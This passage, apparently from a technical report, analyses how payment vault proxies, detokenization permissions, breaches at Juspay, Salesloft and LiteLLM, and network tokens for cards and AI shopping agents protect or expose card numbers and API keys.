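The long string identifies a stored card, and the part after the vertical bar picks the card number out of the record. Basis Theory evaluates the expression before forwarding the request. The merchant can add steps that reformat the value, such as turning the month 3 into 03 or the year 2025 into 25. These steps are useful because processors expect different formats and the merchant doesn't have the value to reformat itself.

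Basis Theory calls this an ephemeral proxy, because the merchant doesn't have to set anything up beforehand. According to Basis Theory's *Invoke Ephemeral Proxy*, one request can include up to 20 tokens.

### Field paths and markers

VGS's field paths suit old software because the program handles an alias as it would a card number, and the swapping rules live in VGS's dashboard. But a mistake in those rules can go unnoticed. According to VGS's *FAQ*, if the path or field doesn't match, VGS forwards the request unchanged and reports no error. It also sends an alias on unchanged if the vault no longer holds the value behind it.

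If Checkout.com renamed its "number" field and the shop updated its software but not its route, Checkout.com would receive the alias 4111118052331111, which passes the Luhn check. The payment would probably fail at the issuer, and the shop might take a while to find out why. With bad luck, the alias would match someone else's real card, although the expiry date would probably be wrong.

Basis Theory's markers make such mistakes easier to find. If an expression refers to a token that doesn't exist, Basis Theory rejects the whole request with an error that identifies the token.

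Markers work anywhere in the body, which is a drawback. An intruder who can change the shop's requests could put the expression for the card number in the "full_name" field. The processor would then store the PAN as a customer's name, and might print it on receipts or return it in a reply. The VGS route to Checkout.com would prevent this because it reveals the PAN only in the "number" field. But a merchant could lose that protection by using another option that VGS's *Selecting Data Elements to Redact or Reveal* describes, which is to choose values with a regular expression, a search pattern that can match text in any field.

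Yuno's *Invoke Forward Proxy* describes a newer service, still in beta, that uses markers much as Basis Theory does. The service fills in markers anywhere in the body or headers but rejects them in the destination's web address. Servers commonly log the addresses of requests, so a PAN in an address could end up in several companies' logs.

Field paths are therefore better if the merchant worries about what an intruder might write in a request. Markers are more convenient for a developer who controls the whole request and wants errors to be obvious.

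### Who chooses the destination?

An intruder on the shop's server would find both the aliases and the credentials for the proxy. If the proxy lets callers choose any destination, the intruder can have it send the card numbers to their own server. Basis Theory requires a secure connection and a hostname instead of an IP address, but anyone can set up a website that meets both conditions. At 20 tokens per request, a million cards would take 50,000 requests.

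Permission to use a card number then amounts to permission to read it. *Vault Proxy*, from Footprint, a company that stores identity and card data, describes, for example, an endpoint called "reflect" that fills in the markers and returns the completed text to the caller. This is useful for testing, but a merchant that wants to keep PANs off its server has to make sure the server can't use the endpoint.

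The usual defence is to fix the destination in advance. Basis Theory's *Invoke Pre-Configured Proxy* describes a proxy with a stored destination and a key that identifies the proxy. Basis Theory ignores any header in the caller's request that names another destination. The merchant should also turn off ephemeral proxies for its account, since an intruder could otherwise use one of those. VGS rejects requests to any host that the merchant hasn't listed. To add a host, an intruder would need access to the merchant's VGS account, which logs each change to a route.

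Even with a fixed host, an intruder could misuse the aliases, because many merchants share the same processor. The intruder could open a merchant account at Checkout.com, send the shop's aliases there with that account's API key, and charge the cards. The host and path would be correct, though the intruder would still have to pass the processor's checks on new merchants. Basis Theory forwards whatever login details the caller supplies for the destination. The conditions in VGS's *Intercepting Request and Response Payloads* cover a message's method, path, content type and status code, but not the account that will receive the money.

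### Stripe's approved destinations

Stripe keeps tighter control. In Stripe's *Forward card details to third-party API endpoints*, the merchant puts neither an alias nor a marker in the body. It leaves the card fields blank, names the stored card separately and lists the details that Stripe should insert:

```
Stored card:   {{PAYMENT_METHOD_ID}}
Destination:   https://endpoint-url/v1/payments
Replacements:  card_number, card_expiry, card_cvc, cardholder_name

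The merchant writes                  The destination receives
   amount:      1000                    amount:      1000
   number:      ""                      number:      "4242424242424242"
   cvc:         ""                      cvc:         "123"
   holderName:  ""                      holderName:  "First Last"
```

Stripe knows which field holds the card number at each destination, so a caller can't have the number inserted in the order reference. It forwards requests only to endpoints that it supports and has set up for the merchant. The published list includes 26 companies, among them Expedia, Rewards Network, the fraud-screening company Accertify, and the processors Adyen, Braintree, Checkout.com and Worldpay. Most entries specify the path as well as the host. For Checkout.com, Stripe permits only `/tokens` and `/payments`.

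The list also includes rival vaults such as VGS and Basis Theory, and a merchant can add its own vault if it complies with PCI DSS. A merchant could therefore send its card numbers to a vault with looser rules and forward them anywhere from there. But the merchant has to arrange this with Stripe's staff first, which would be hard for an intruder on the merchant's server.

Stripe also asks the merchant to register hashes of its API keys for the destination in advance. Presumably Stripe checks the key in each request against these hashes and refuses the request if none match. That would stop the intruder with their own Checkout.com account.

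This control makes the service less flexible. Stripe offers it only to businesses that have a dedicated account team, which probably excludes the shoe shop. *Forward API*, from the payment company Rainforest, describes a less restrictive rule. Rainforest needs no direct integration with a recipient, but it verifies that each one has the right certification, such as PCI DSS for card data.

| Service | How the merchant marks the value | Who sets the destination | What happens to the reply |
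|---|---|---|---|
| VGS | An alias in a field named in the route | The merchant, in advance | Unchanged, unless a filter redacts it |
| Basis Theory, ephemeral | A marker anywhere in the body | The caller, in each request | Unchanged |
| Basis Theory, pre-configured | A marker anywhere in the body | The merchant, in advance | The merchant's own code can change it |
| Stripe | A blank field and a list of details to insert | The caller, from endpoints Stripe has set up | Stripe removes the card data it identifies |

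### Encoded, signed and encrypted requests

A proxy can replace an alias only if it can find it. Some services require the sender to encode a value in base64, which rewrites it using a set of 64 characters. The alias `tok_abc` becomes `dG9rX2FiYw==`, which a proxy searching for aliases won't match. VGS solves this by encoding the real value first and then creating an alias for the result, so the shop can send the alias as it is.

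Signatures cause more trouble, because an outbound proxy changes the request after the sender has signed it. Many services require the sender to compute a code from the whole body with a secret key. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the codes differ, since somebody may have altered it on the way. If the shoe shop signs a body containing 4111118052331111, the processor checks the signature against a body containing 4111111111111111, and the check fails.

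The proxy therefore has to sign the request after the swap. VGS's *Performing Cryptographic Operations on Sensitive Data* describes signing, hashing and encryption as common requirements, and says customers can write their own Python-based code to run inside VGS. PayPal's *Cryptography* describes ready-made functions for the Braintree service. Either way, the proxy needs the merchant's signing keys as well as the card numbers. Custom code also handles the real values, so an error in it could expose them.

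One of PayPal's examples computes an unkeyed MD5 hash of the card number and the cardholder's name, and puts the hash in the web address of the request. This does no harm in the example, which sends the request to a test site. In a live system, anyone who found the address in a log and knew the customer's name could recover the card number by guessing, because the hash is unkeyed.

A proxy can't swap an alias inside an encrypted request body, because it can't see the alias. Adyen describes requiring this kind of encryption for payments made through AI shopping agents. The platform that runs the agent signs the shopper's payment details, then encrypts them before sending them to Adyen. A platform that held only an alias would need a proxy to insert the PAN, sign the message and encrypt it, in that order.

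### Replies that contain the card number

The shop can still receive the PAN in the proxy's reply, even if its request contained only an alias. Basis Theory and Yuno return the destination's errors unchanged. If the second processor rejected a payment with the message "Card 4111111111111111 does not support this currency", the shop's server would receive the PAN and probably write it to an error log, where nobody expects to find card data.

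A careful processor wouldn't quote a full card number, but merchants also use these proxies to reach insurers, loyalty schemes and other companies with less experience handling cards, and those companies might.

Stripe removes the card data it identifies from replies before it passes them on. With VGS, the merchant has to set up a filter for the reply, and a filter for a field called "number" won't catch a PAN in the middle of an error message. VGS's documentation gives a search pattern for any 16 digits in a row, which would catch an unbroken 16-digit PAN there but miss one with spaces or a 15-digit American Express number. It might also replace a 16-digit order number. A merchant using Basis Theory can write code to clean up replies, but only for a pre-configured proxy.

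Stripe returns status code 200, which means success, whenever the destination replies, even if that reply is an error. It puts the destination's own status code inside the response. A shop that checked only the outer code would treat a refused request as completed and might ship the goods.

### Timeouts and double charges

A proxy adds another place where a payment can stall. Basis Theory times out if the destination takes more than 25 seconds to respond. VGS's default timeout for outbound requests is 35 seconds. Yuno's is 30 seconds, which the merchant can raise to 120. Stripe waits for less than a minute.

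When the proxy times out, the processor may still be handling the payment. It might charge the customer £60 in the 26th second, after the shop has received an error. If the shop then tries again, the customer pays twice.

Merchants can prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a unique label for each intended payment. A processor that receives the same key twice makes only one charge. Stripe's forwarding service uses a separate key. If the merchant reuses Stripe's key, Stripe replays its earlier response, including any error, without contacting the processor again. To retry safely, the merchant needs a new key for Stripe and the old key for the processor.

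An outage at the proxy is worse than a slow reply. A shop that added a second processor as a backup may still depend on one vault company for all its payments through both.

### Moving to another vendor

Aliases tie the merchant to the company that issued them. VGS gives each vault its own aliases, and a merchant can't move an alias from one vault to another, even within VGS. The merchant can send the card numbers through VGS to a new vault, but that vault will issue new tokens for them.

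The shoe shop would then have to replace every alias in its order database, sales records and refund tool. If it missed the sales records, a customer's old and new purchases would no longer appear to come from the same card. The new vendor would also have to offer aliases in a format that the shop's old software accepts. A shop can make a later change of vendor easier by giving each stored card its own internal number and keeping the vendor's aliases in a single table.

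Stripe will forward cards to rival vaults, so a merchant can copy its cards elsewhere before leaving. However, Stripe doesn't forward card details that customers saved with Link, its own payment wallet.

### From card numbers to API keys

The shop's requests to a second processor contain another secret besides the PAN, namely the API key for its account there. Vault companies extended their proxies to cover these keys too. VGS's advice about base64 is in fact about API keys, and VGS's *Headers* gives a complete example. The merchant stores a key in the vault and sends its alias in a header called "Secret". A short program inside VGS removes that header, reveals the key and adds it to the request as a bearer credential:

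```
The merchant sends
   Secret: tok_sandbox_vvLyaGWnxm5msxd8Zh3QS1

The destination receives
   Authorization: Bearer FNfcatCkg5yqh5mPBEwuxbbV...
```

The merchant can also write the key's alias into the program, so that its server sends neither the key nor the alias. Footprint similarly recommends storing the destination's login details in the proxy's settings.

The sample reply includes a tracing number from Amazon's servers that encodes the time of the request, 21 March 2022. That was about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so VGS had used a payment proxy to swap an alias for an API key before most developers needed to hide keys from a language model.

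The merchant's server still needs one real secret, the username and password for the proxy, which VGS tells customers to treat like an API key. An intruder who takes over the server can use these credentials to send requests with the hidden keys, even without learning the keys.

VGS's test also shows how a hidden key can leak. The destination was an echo server, which returns whatever it receives, so the reply contained the real key in full. This helps a developer with a test key confirm that the swap worked. But if an AI agent could send a live key to such a server, the reply would put the key in the agent's context window.

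## Vaults as targets and the right to turn tokens back

A vault company that serves a thousand shops might keep ten million card numbers in one place, whereas a thief might once have had to break into all those shops to get them. The company can probably guard the numbers much better than the shops could, but a thief who gets past its defences can take them all. In its 2011 guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council wrote that the vault is often "the most attractive target for attackers", and that it may need stronger protection than PCI DSS requires.

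A vault that never released a PAN would be useless for payments, so some people or programs must have the right to request one. A thief may find it easier to steal a credential from one of them than to break into the vault.

### Holding, using and reading

A program can have three different rights over a stored card number, and developers often grant more than the program needs.

| Right | Who needs it in the shoe shop | What an intruder gains |
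|---|---|---|
| Hold the token | Sales analysis database | Purchase histories |
| Have the PAN used on its behalf | Payment server | Payments and other requests to permitted destinations |
| Read the PAN | An employee who handles disputes | The card numbers |

An application can put any token's identifier in a request to Basis Theory's proxy, but Basis Theory checks whether the application has permission to use that token. If it doesn't, Basis Theory rejects the request with error 403, the standard code for a refusal. A thief who copies the identifiers from the order database therefore cannot use them to access or charge the cards.

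If a caller can choose where the proxy sends a card number, the right to use the number amounts to the right to read it. The shop therefore has to restrict destinations as well as permissions.

Many merchants never need to read a PAN. The Council recommends choosing a product that doesn't return PANs once it has issued tokens. It also advises suppliers not to return them unless the merchant has expressly agreed and understands how this affects its compliance duties.

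### Who is asking?

The vault has to identify the person or program making each request. In its 2015 guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council recommends a unique identity for every person, program and system with access. People should log in with at least two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical key. Programs should use mutual authentication, in which the vault also proves its identity to the caller.

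If the shoe shop's payment server and dispute tool shared one credential, the vault couldn't give them different rights. The log wouldn't show which one had requested a card, and the shop couldn't revoke one program's access without revoking the other's.

The Council also recommends separation of duties, so that the people who use or administer tokens can't see PANs. Otherwise one dishonest employee could grant a permission and then use it. VGS offers read, write and admin roles for each vault. Its customers typically let engineers change settings only in a test vault, and an automated service account copies those settings to the live one. An engineer alone then can't redirect live card numbers, but someone who stole the service account's credentials could.

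### A stolen credential, with and without a limit

Suppose a thief steals the credential that the shop's dispute tool uses to read PANs, and also copies the order database, which holds a million tokens. Staff normally look up about 40 cards a day. The vault can handle 50 requests a second, and nobody notices the theft for 12 days.

| Limit on detokenization | Cards stolen in 12 days | Time to steal all million |
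|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 100 an hour | 28,800 | 417 days |
| 200 a day | 2,400 | 13.7 years |

The daily limit is five times what the staff need, yet it protects more than 99% of the cards. It has to apply to the shop as a whole, because otherwise a thief who could create credentials would get a new allowance with each one.

A patient thief could still take 40 cards a day, or 480 in all, without coming near the limit. Alerts might catch this if the requests came at night or concerned orders that no customer had disputed. The Council asks vendors to document what normal requests look like, so the system can record anything unusual and notify staff. Its suggested responses to a break-in include refusing requests from the affected system, issuing new tokens and re-encrypting the stored PANs with new keys.

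Limits are less useful for a busy payment server. If the shop charges 20,000 customers a day, a limit high enough to allow this would also let a thief read 240,000 cards in 12 days. The payment server should have no right to read PANs.

### Keys, customers and logs

A rate limit can't stop a thief who copies the vault's database along with the key that decrypts it. The Council therefore recommends managing the keys in secure cryptographic hardware. If the hardware decrypts PANs without releasing the key, an intruder on the vault's server has to keep sending requests to the hardware, and loses access once the operator shuts them out. Backups need the same protection as the original because last month's copy would be just as useful to a thief.

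The Council warns that when several customers share a vault, a single break-in is more likely to affect them all. VGS isolates each vault and lets a customer create as many as it likes, for instance one for each part of the business. This limits what a thief can do with one customer's credential, but it helps less against someone who takes over the operator's administrative systems, which may be able to reach every vault.

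The vault should log every request to create a token or turn one back into a PAN, without recording full PANs in the log. Logs can't prevent a theft, but they can show how large it was. If they show that the thief read 2,400 card numbers, issuers can replace those cards for about $24,000, using the earlier estimate of $10 a card. Without reliable logs, issuers might have to replace all one million cards for $10 million.

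### The break-ins at Juspay and Salesloft

An intruder broke into Juspay, a payments company in Bengaluru, on 18 August 2020. According to Business Today, the intruder used an old Amazon cloud access key that Juspay had failed to replace. CISO MAG reports that a sudden rise in load on a data store set off an automatic alert, and Juspay's engineers shut down the affected server.

The following January, a security researcher said someone was selling the data of nearly 100 million cardholders. Juspay disputed the number. The Tribune's *Masked card data of 3.5 crore Indians breached, not 10 crore* gives the company's count of about 35 million records, each with a partly hidden card number and a card fingerprint. Some customers' email addresses and phone numbers leaked too. Juspay keeps data in separate systems according to its sensitivity, and it said no full card numbers had leaked.

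The separation seems to have worked, but the fingerprints could still have exposed the card numbers if they were unkeyed hashes. Juspay's founder told Gadgets 360 that the partly hidden numbers showed the first four and last four digits, which leaves ten million possibilities that pass the Luhn check for a 16-digit card. A graphics card testing a billion such hashes a second could have recovered each number in a hundredth of a second, and all 35 million in about four days. In 2011, the Council had warned about storing hashed and truncated PANs together.

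A 2025 theft from the software company Salesloft was closer to the problem of AI agents. Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot for company websites. Customers connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift held OAuth access tokens for many companies' accounts.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth access tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update did not explain how they had got into the GitHub account.

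*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google advisory, reports that attackers used stolen OAuth access tokens to export large amounts of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. They needed only the tokens, as Salesforce itself had no flaw for them to exploit. The exports began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon access keys, so one theft could lead to others.

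Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's OAuth access tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect the two services but gave no sign in its notice that the credentials had already been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 28 August, Google warned that the theft extended beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every credential stored in Drift as compromised. Those customers depended on Salesloft to protect the copies it held, no matter how well they protected their own computers.

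### Attacks on AI gateways in 2026

An AI gateway passes a company's requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds the API keys those providers require. It therefore works much like a vault with an outbound proxy. Attackers exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies run on their own servers, twice in five weeks in the spring of 2026.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Customers who ran the official packaged version of the gateway were unaffected because it specified exact versions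 of its components.

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports more than five hours. The software had around 3.4 million downloads a day. If downloads were spread evenly, about 94,000 would have occurred in 40 minutes, or 760,000 over the longer period. Both figures are upper limits on the number of infected computers, since some downloads would have been of older versions and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

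The April attack targeted the stored keys directly, through an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, the same type of weakness that let a hacker into CardSystems in 2004. Anyone who could reach the gateway over the network could exploit it without logging in. SecurityWeek reports that the first attacks came 36 hours after a public database listed the flaw, and that the attackers targeted three tables containing API keys, providers' credentials and the gateway's settings. SC Media points out that a gateway also handles the company's prompts and the models' replies, so an intruder may get much more than keys.

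More cases followed in the autumn. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who stole GitHub access tokens with a leaked master key that nobody had revoked, and published a malicious software package. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a break-in at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users. Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026) covers breaches at three more companies that serve software developers, and reports that hackers have been stealing access tokens for AI services to run models on other people's accounts.

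Attackers have also begun using AI agents to look for exposed gateways and steal the keys inside, in a campaign described in Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Amazon detected the campaign with decoy servers, so the evidence doesn't show how many real companies lost keys.

The known causes in these cases are mostly mundane: keys that nobody had replaced or revoked, a compromised code account and an ordinary database flaw. None of the attackers needed to work out a secret from its stand-in. None of these attacks emptied a vault of full card numbers either. That is mildly reassuring about payment vaults, but a handful of public cases can't establish how safe they are.

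### One vault or a thousand shops?

In 2007, David Hogan argued that a few specialists could protect card numbers better than millions of shops, and his argument holds up well on average losses. Suppose a thousand shops store 10,000 cards each, and each shop has a 2% chance of a break-in every year. On average, thieves would break into 20 shops and steal 200,000 cards a year. If one vault holds all ten million cards and has a 0.2% yearly chance of losing them all, the average falls to 20,000. The vault loses fewer cards on average as long as its yearly risk is below 2%, so it only has to be safer than a typical shop.

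A bad year would be much worse with the vault than the average suggests. Most years would bring no thefts, but one could bring the loss of all ten million cards, and issuers might struggle to replace so many at once. Thieves would also put more effort into attacking the vault, because at $5 a card, one shop's numbers would sell for $50,000 and the vault's for $50 million, although so many stolen cards would probably push the price down. The vault's operator therefore can't assume that it will face the same attackers as a shop.

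However, scattered stores are less independent than the example assumes, and spreading secrets across them gives little protection if one attack works on all of them. In September 2026, one attacker used a single flaw to break into thousands of online shops that ran the same software. LiteLLM's customers had the same problem because they all depended on the same code, even though each ran its own gateway.

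A specialist vault seems the better choice for card numbers, provided that it isolates its customers from one another and few of the customers' programs can read the numbers. If every shop keeps a credential that can read all of that shop's cards, a thief can still attack the shops one by one, and the vault becomes an additional target.

The case for trusting a specialist with secrets is weaker for AI gateways. A card vault has to comply with PCI DSS, but a small team can release a gateway that thousands of companies trust with their keys without passing any comparable audit. Those companies may take on the concentrated risk without getting a specialist's care. A company that adopts a gateway should at least keep it off the public internet, install security fixes within hours and give it keys with low spending limits.

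### Outages and changing vendors

If a central vault fails, it can also stop every customer's business at once. The Council recommends that tokenization hardware stop processing if the tokenization mechanism fails, because continuing could expose PANs. This is safer for the cards but may leave the shoe shop unable to take payments. A vault that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year, and the outages affect all its merchants at the same time.

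Emergency measures after a theft can have the same effect. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access, every customer lost the connection until they set it up again, whether or not thieves had touched their data. Google also switched off Drift's connection to Workspace email accounts while it investigated.

The shop could keep a second copy of its card numbers with another vault company, which would help in an outage but give thieves a second place to steal them from. A small shop might reasonably accept a few hours of lost sales instead, while a large retailer that would lose millions of pounds in an hour has a stronger case for paying to secure two vaults.

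Security rules can also make it harder to leave a vendor. The Council advises against converting one vendor's tokens directly into another's, so that the two sets stay independent. The old vendor therefore has to turn each token back into a PAN before the new vendor can issue its own token. At 100 cards an hour, moving the shop's million cards would take 417 days, the same time as stealing them.

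The vendor therefore has to lift the limit for a planned export, which should preferably go straight to the new vault so that the PANs never pass through the shop. The shop should get the vendor to promise this in the contract before it hands over any cards, since it will have little bargaining power afterwards. The export procedure also needs protection, because a thief who could impersonate the shop and request a transfer to a false vault would get all the cards at once. The vendor should therefore confirm the request and the destination with at least two people at the shop.

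## Network tokens limited by merchant, device and transaction

A vault protects stored card numbers from thieves, but it still has to release the PAN for each payment, and a PAN stolen after that would work at many other shops. Card networks address this with network tokens, which replace the PAN in the payment system and work only under set conditions. If a thief copies the shoe shop's network token and tries to buy a phone with it elsewhere, the network can refuse the payment.

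### How far each token travels

When the shoe shop uses its own token to charge a returning customer, the processor looks up the PAN and sends it through the acquirer and the card network to the issuer. A network token instead replaces the PAN all the way to the token service provider, which issues network tokens and runs the vault that links them to PANs.

```
Shop's own token
  shop --token--> processor --PAN----> acquirer --PAN----> network --PAN--> issuer
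                  (vault)

Network token
  shop --token--> processor --token--> acquirer --token--> network --PAN--> issuer

(vault)
```

The token service provider is usually the card network. When EMVCo published its first specification in 2014, the four major networks were the only providers in the United States, according to Pandy and Crowe. Other companies have since become providers, mostly in countries with their own domestic payment networks. They must meet the card networks' requirements, and those that run a vault must also comply with PCI DSS. In the examples below, the network is the provider.

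A shop can use both kinds of token at once. EMVCo's short introduction, *EMV® Payment Tokenisation*, says network tokens are compatible with the tokens acquirers issue. The shoe shop could keep its processor's token in the order database, in whatever format its old software accepts, while the processor stores the network token and uses it for payments.

### Issuing a token

Before it can ask for tokens, a company has to register with the provider as a token requestor and receive an identifier. EMVCo's *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2023), a much longer guide to use cases, describes how an online shop would then save a customer's card:

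1. The customer types the PAN and related details into the shop's website or app.
2. The shop sends them to the token service provider with its requestor identifier, and doesn't store the PAN.
3. The provider asks the issuer to check that the request is legitimate.
4. If the issuer approves, the provider creates a token for that card and that shop.
5. The shop stores the token. The customer may never know that it exists.

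The shop handles the PAN briefly in this process, so network tokens don't prevent theft at the point of entry. A phone wallet keeps the PAN from shops, because the wallet company requests the token and puts it on the phone before the customer shops. A small online shop can also use an aggregator, a company that requests tokens on its behalf.

Without the issuer's check in step 3, a thief could exchange a stolen PAN for a valid token. The provider records which check was done and who did it. Pandy and Crowe explain that this record helps determine the token's risk score.

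A shop can replace the PANs it has already stored with tokens without the customers being present. It sends the PANs in bulk and receives tokens for the eligible ones, although it may have to deal with several providers if its customers use cards from different networks.

### Paying with a token

Suppose the customer returns to buy another £60 pair of shoes:

1. The customer chooses the saved card, which the checkout page identifies by the last four digits of the PAN.
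2. The shop retrieves the token and sends a payment request. The request includes the amount, the shop's merchant identifier and a code that marks it as an online purchase. It may also include a cryptogram.
3. The processor and acquirer pass the request to the network.
4. The network compares these details with the limits recorded for the token, and verifies the cryptogram if there is one. This is the domain check.
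5. If the request passes, the network replaces the token with the PAN and forwards the request to the issuer.
6. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and the answer goes back to the shop.

A token can pass the domain check and still fail at the issuer, for instance because the account is empty.

A token's limits depend on how the customer will use it. EMVCo describes tokens for a particular device or merchant. A guest checkout token works for a single purchase by the customer and any later charges arising from it, such as the charge for the second parcel of a split order. The Berlin Group adds that a provider can limit a token by transaction type, date range or channel.

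### What goes into a cryptogram

Anyone who reads the three-digit code on the back of a card can use it again. A cryptogram works for only one payment. When a customer taps a phone on a shop's card reader, the phone computes the cryptogram from a secret key and details of the sale, which typically include these (the values are invented):

```
Amount                     60.00
Currency                   GBP
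Date                       5 December 2026
Payment counter            142
Reader's random number     7F3A91C2
                 + secret key  -->  cryptogram
```

The network or issuer can repeat the calculation. If a thief changes the amount to £600, the result no longer matches. If the thief sends the original message again, the counter shows that the phone has already made that payment, and the second reader would also have chosen a different random number. The secret key never appears in the message, so intercepting one payment doesn't help the thief make another.

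An online shop charging a saved card has no phone to compute the cryptogram, so it typically requests a new one from the token service provider for each purchase. The inputs to the cryptogram vary between networks. Because the shop's server can request cryptograms, an intruder on that server might be able to request them too.

### A token stolen from one shop and tried at another

A thief who copies the shoe shop's network tokens can't use one to buy a £600 phone from an electronics shop, because each token is limited to use at the shoe shop.

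| Attempt | Merchant check | Cryptogram check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics shop, no cryptogram | Fails | Nothing to check | Refused |
| Electronics shop, cryptogram copied from an earlier shoe sale | Fails | Fails | Refused |
| Electronics shop, fresh and valid cryptogram | Fails | Passes | Refused |
| Shoe shop, through its own server, no cryptogram | Passes | Nothing to check | May go through |

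The electronics shop's merchant identifier is enough to stop the first three attempts. The thief can't change the identifier through the checkout page, because the shop and its acquirer supply it. A copied bearer API key, by contrast, works for whoever holds it unless the provider has added limits.

A phone wallet's token, by contrast, has to work at many merchants. If the thief finds one in the shoe shop's records and sends it to the electronics shop without a cryptogram, the network should refuse it. With a valid cryptogram the payment could succeed, because the token is allowed at the electronics shop, but the thief would need the phone, and normally a way to unlock it, to produce the cryptogram.

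The last row of the table shows the weak point. An intruder who controls the shoe shop's server can send requests with the right merchant identifier, and the network may have no basis for rejecting them. A network token is therefore still a high-value token at the shop that holds it, though a thief can use it only there.

### Payments without a cryptogram

EMVCo's guide treats the cryptogram as optional for saved cards. Its worked example of a purchase with a saved card uses the merchant identifier and the online-purchase code instead.

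The guide also omits the cryptogram from its example of a merchant-initiated payment, which a shop makes without the customer's active participation. If the shoe shop sold a monthly sock subscription, the customer would approve the first payment and the shop would initiate the later ones. Instead of a cryptogram, each later request would carry a reference to the original payment and a marker that identifies the request as merchant-initiated.

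Those two fields link the charge to the customer's earlier agreement. They give less assurance than a cryptogram because the shop can store and reuse the reference, so an intruder in the subscription system would find it together with the token. If a network does require cryptograms for merchant-initiated payments, EMVCo says each payment needs its own.

For these payments, the token keeps the same merchant restrictions as in the first purchase, so a thief still couldn't use it at the electronics shop. But the network has no evidence from the customer's device that this month's charge is genuine, or that the customer hasn't cancelled.

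### The PCI Council's conditions

The optional cryptogram also affects how PCI DSS treats network tokens. PCI SSC's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* sets two conditions. First, to guard against fraud, a token must come with a changing cryptogram "and/or other sufficient domain controls" enforced during the payment. Second, it must be infeasible to recover the PAN from the token, even with many tokens or with known pairs of other tokens and PANs.

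The first condition goes beyond most of the Council's 2011 tests, which were mainly about recovering the PAN. Hiding the card number isn't enough, because a network token can itself start a payment. The wording allows a merchant restriction to replace a cryptogram, which fits EMVCo's example of a saved card, but it doesn't define "sufficient". A merchant can hardly test whether the restriction is sufficient, because the network enforces it.

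The usual scope rules still apply to any system that also holds PANs or connects to one that does. The Council also warns that having a chip card reader or accepting mobile payments does not prove that a shop is receiving tokens, because some of those payments still use the PAN.

### Lost phones, new cards and approval rates

Separating the token from the PAN also makes both easier to replace. If a customer loses a phone, the provider can delete that phone's token and issue another to the new phone. The plastic card and the tokens at online shops keep working. If the bank replaces the card, the provider can link each existing token to the new PAN without asking the customer for anything.

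Issuers told Pandy and Crowe that they approved more payments after adopting network tokens, and attributed this partly to having more information about whoever requested the token. The issuers have an interest in the tokens' success, since they take part in the token programmes and earn fees on approved payments. The card networks also say that tokens raise approvals and reduce fraud when promoting them, and have an even more direct interest because they provide the tokens.

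Approvals can rise without a drop in fraud. Suppose the shoe shop has 1,000 sock subscribers. In one month, banks replace 30 of their cards and decline payments on another 20 for insufficient funds. If the shop stores PANs and nobody updates them, 950 payments succeed. With network tokens, 980 succeed. The approval rate rises from 95% to 98%, although none of the failed payments involved fraud. A shop that already paid for a service to update its stored card numbers would see a smaller gain.

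Fraud figures are also hard to interpret because shops that adopt tokens may have better fraud screening, and a customer with a saved card is usually less risky than a stranger who types one in. A fair comparison would look at similar customers at the same shops, with and without tokens. The design should reduce the harm from a stolen database, but it does little to protect a customer who is tricked into typing a PAN into a fake form.

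### Tokens for shopping agents

Giving a shopping agent a PAN to pay with would expose the number to the model, the company that runs it and every checkout page the agent visits. The card networks have adapted their tokens for agents to use instead. Mastercard (2025) launched Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, with "Agentic Tokens" that build on the tokens it already supplied for phone payments and saved cards. The PCI Security Standards Council, in its principles for AI, also suggests payment tokens for agents that buy things.

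Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* explains how an agent can pay at a shop that has made almost no preparations. The shop's content delivery network, the outside servers that pass web pages to visitors, first checks the agent's identity using Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard under which automated visitors cryptographically sign their requests. The shop can admit agents that Mastercard has approved and block unknown ones. The agent then enters its token in the ordinary card form, in a format that fits the existing fields.

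This saves the shop from writing new code, but it also means the agent may type its token into a skimmer's fake form, as a person might. The thief would then have a token instead of a PAN, and the damage would depend on the token's limits. A code that works once, for one merchant, would be of little use by the time the thief tried it.

Visa's programme is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes later additions to the programme, including an Agent Score, an Agentic Directory and tokens that carry more data about a purchase. Visa wants to let merchants and issuers judge whether a payment comes from an approved participant.

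Stripe limits each Shared Payment Token to one merchant, a maximum charge and an expiry time. If a customer asks an agent to buy a pair of £60 shoes, the agent's platform could give the shoe shop a token worth at most £60 that expires in an hour. The shop redeems it through Stripe, which can refuse a charge of £61, a charge made the next day or a charge from another shop. Even an attacker who took complete control of the agent after the token was issued could not use that token to buy anything elsewhere.

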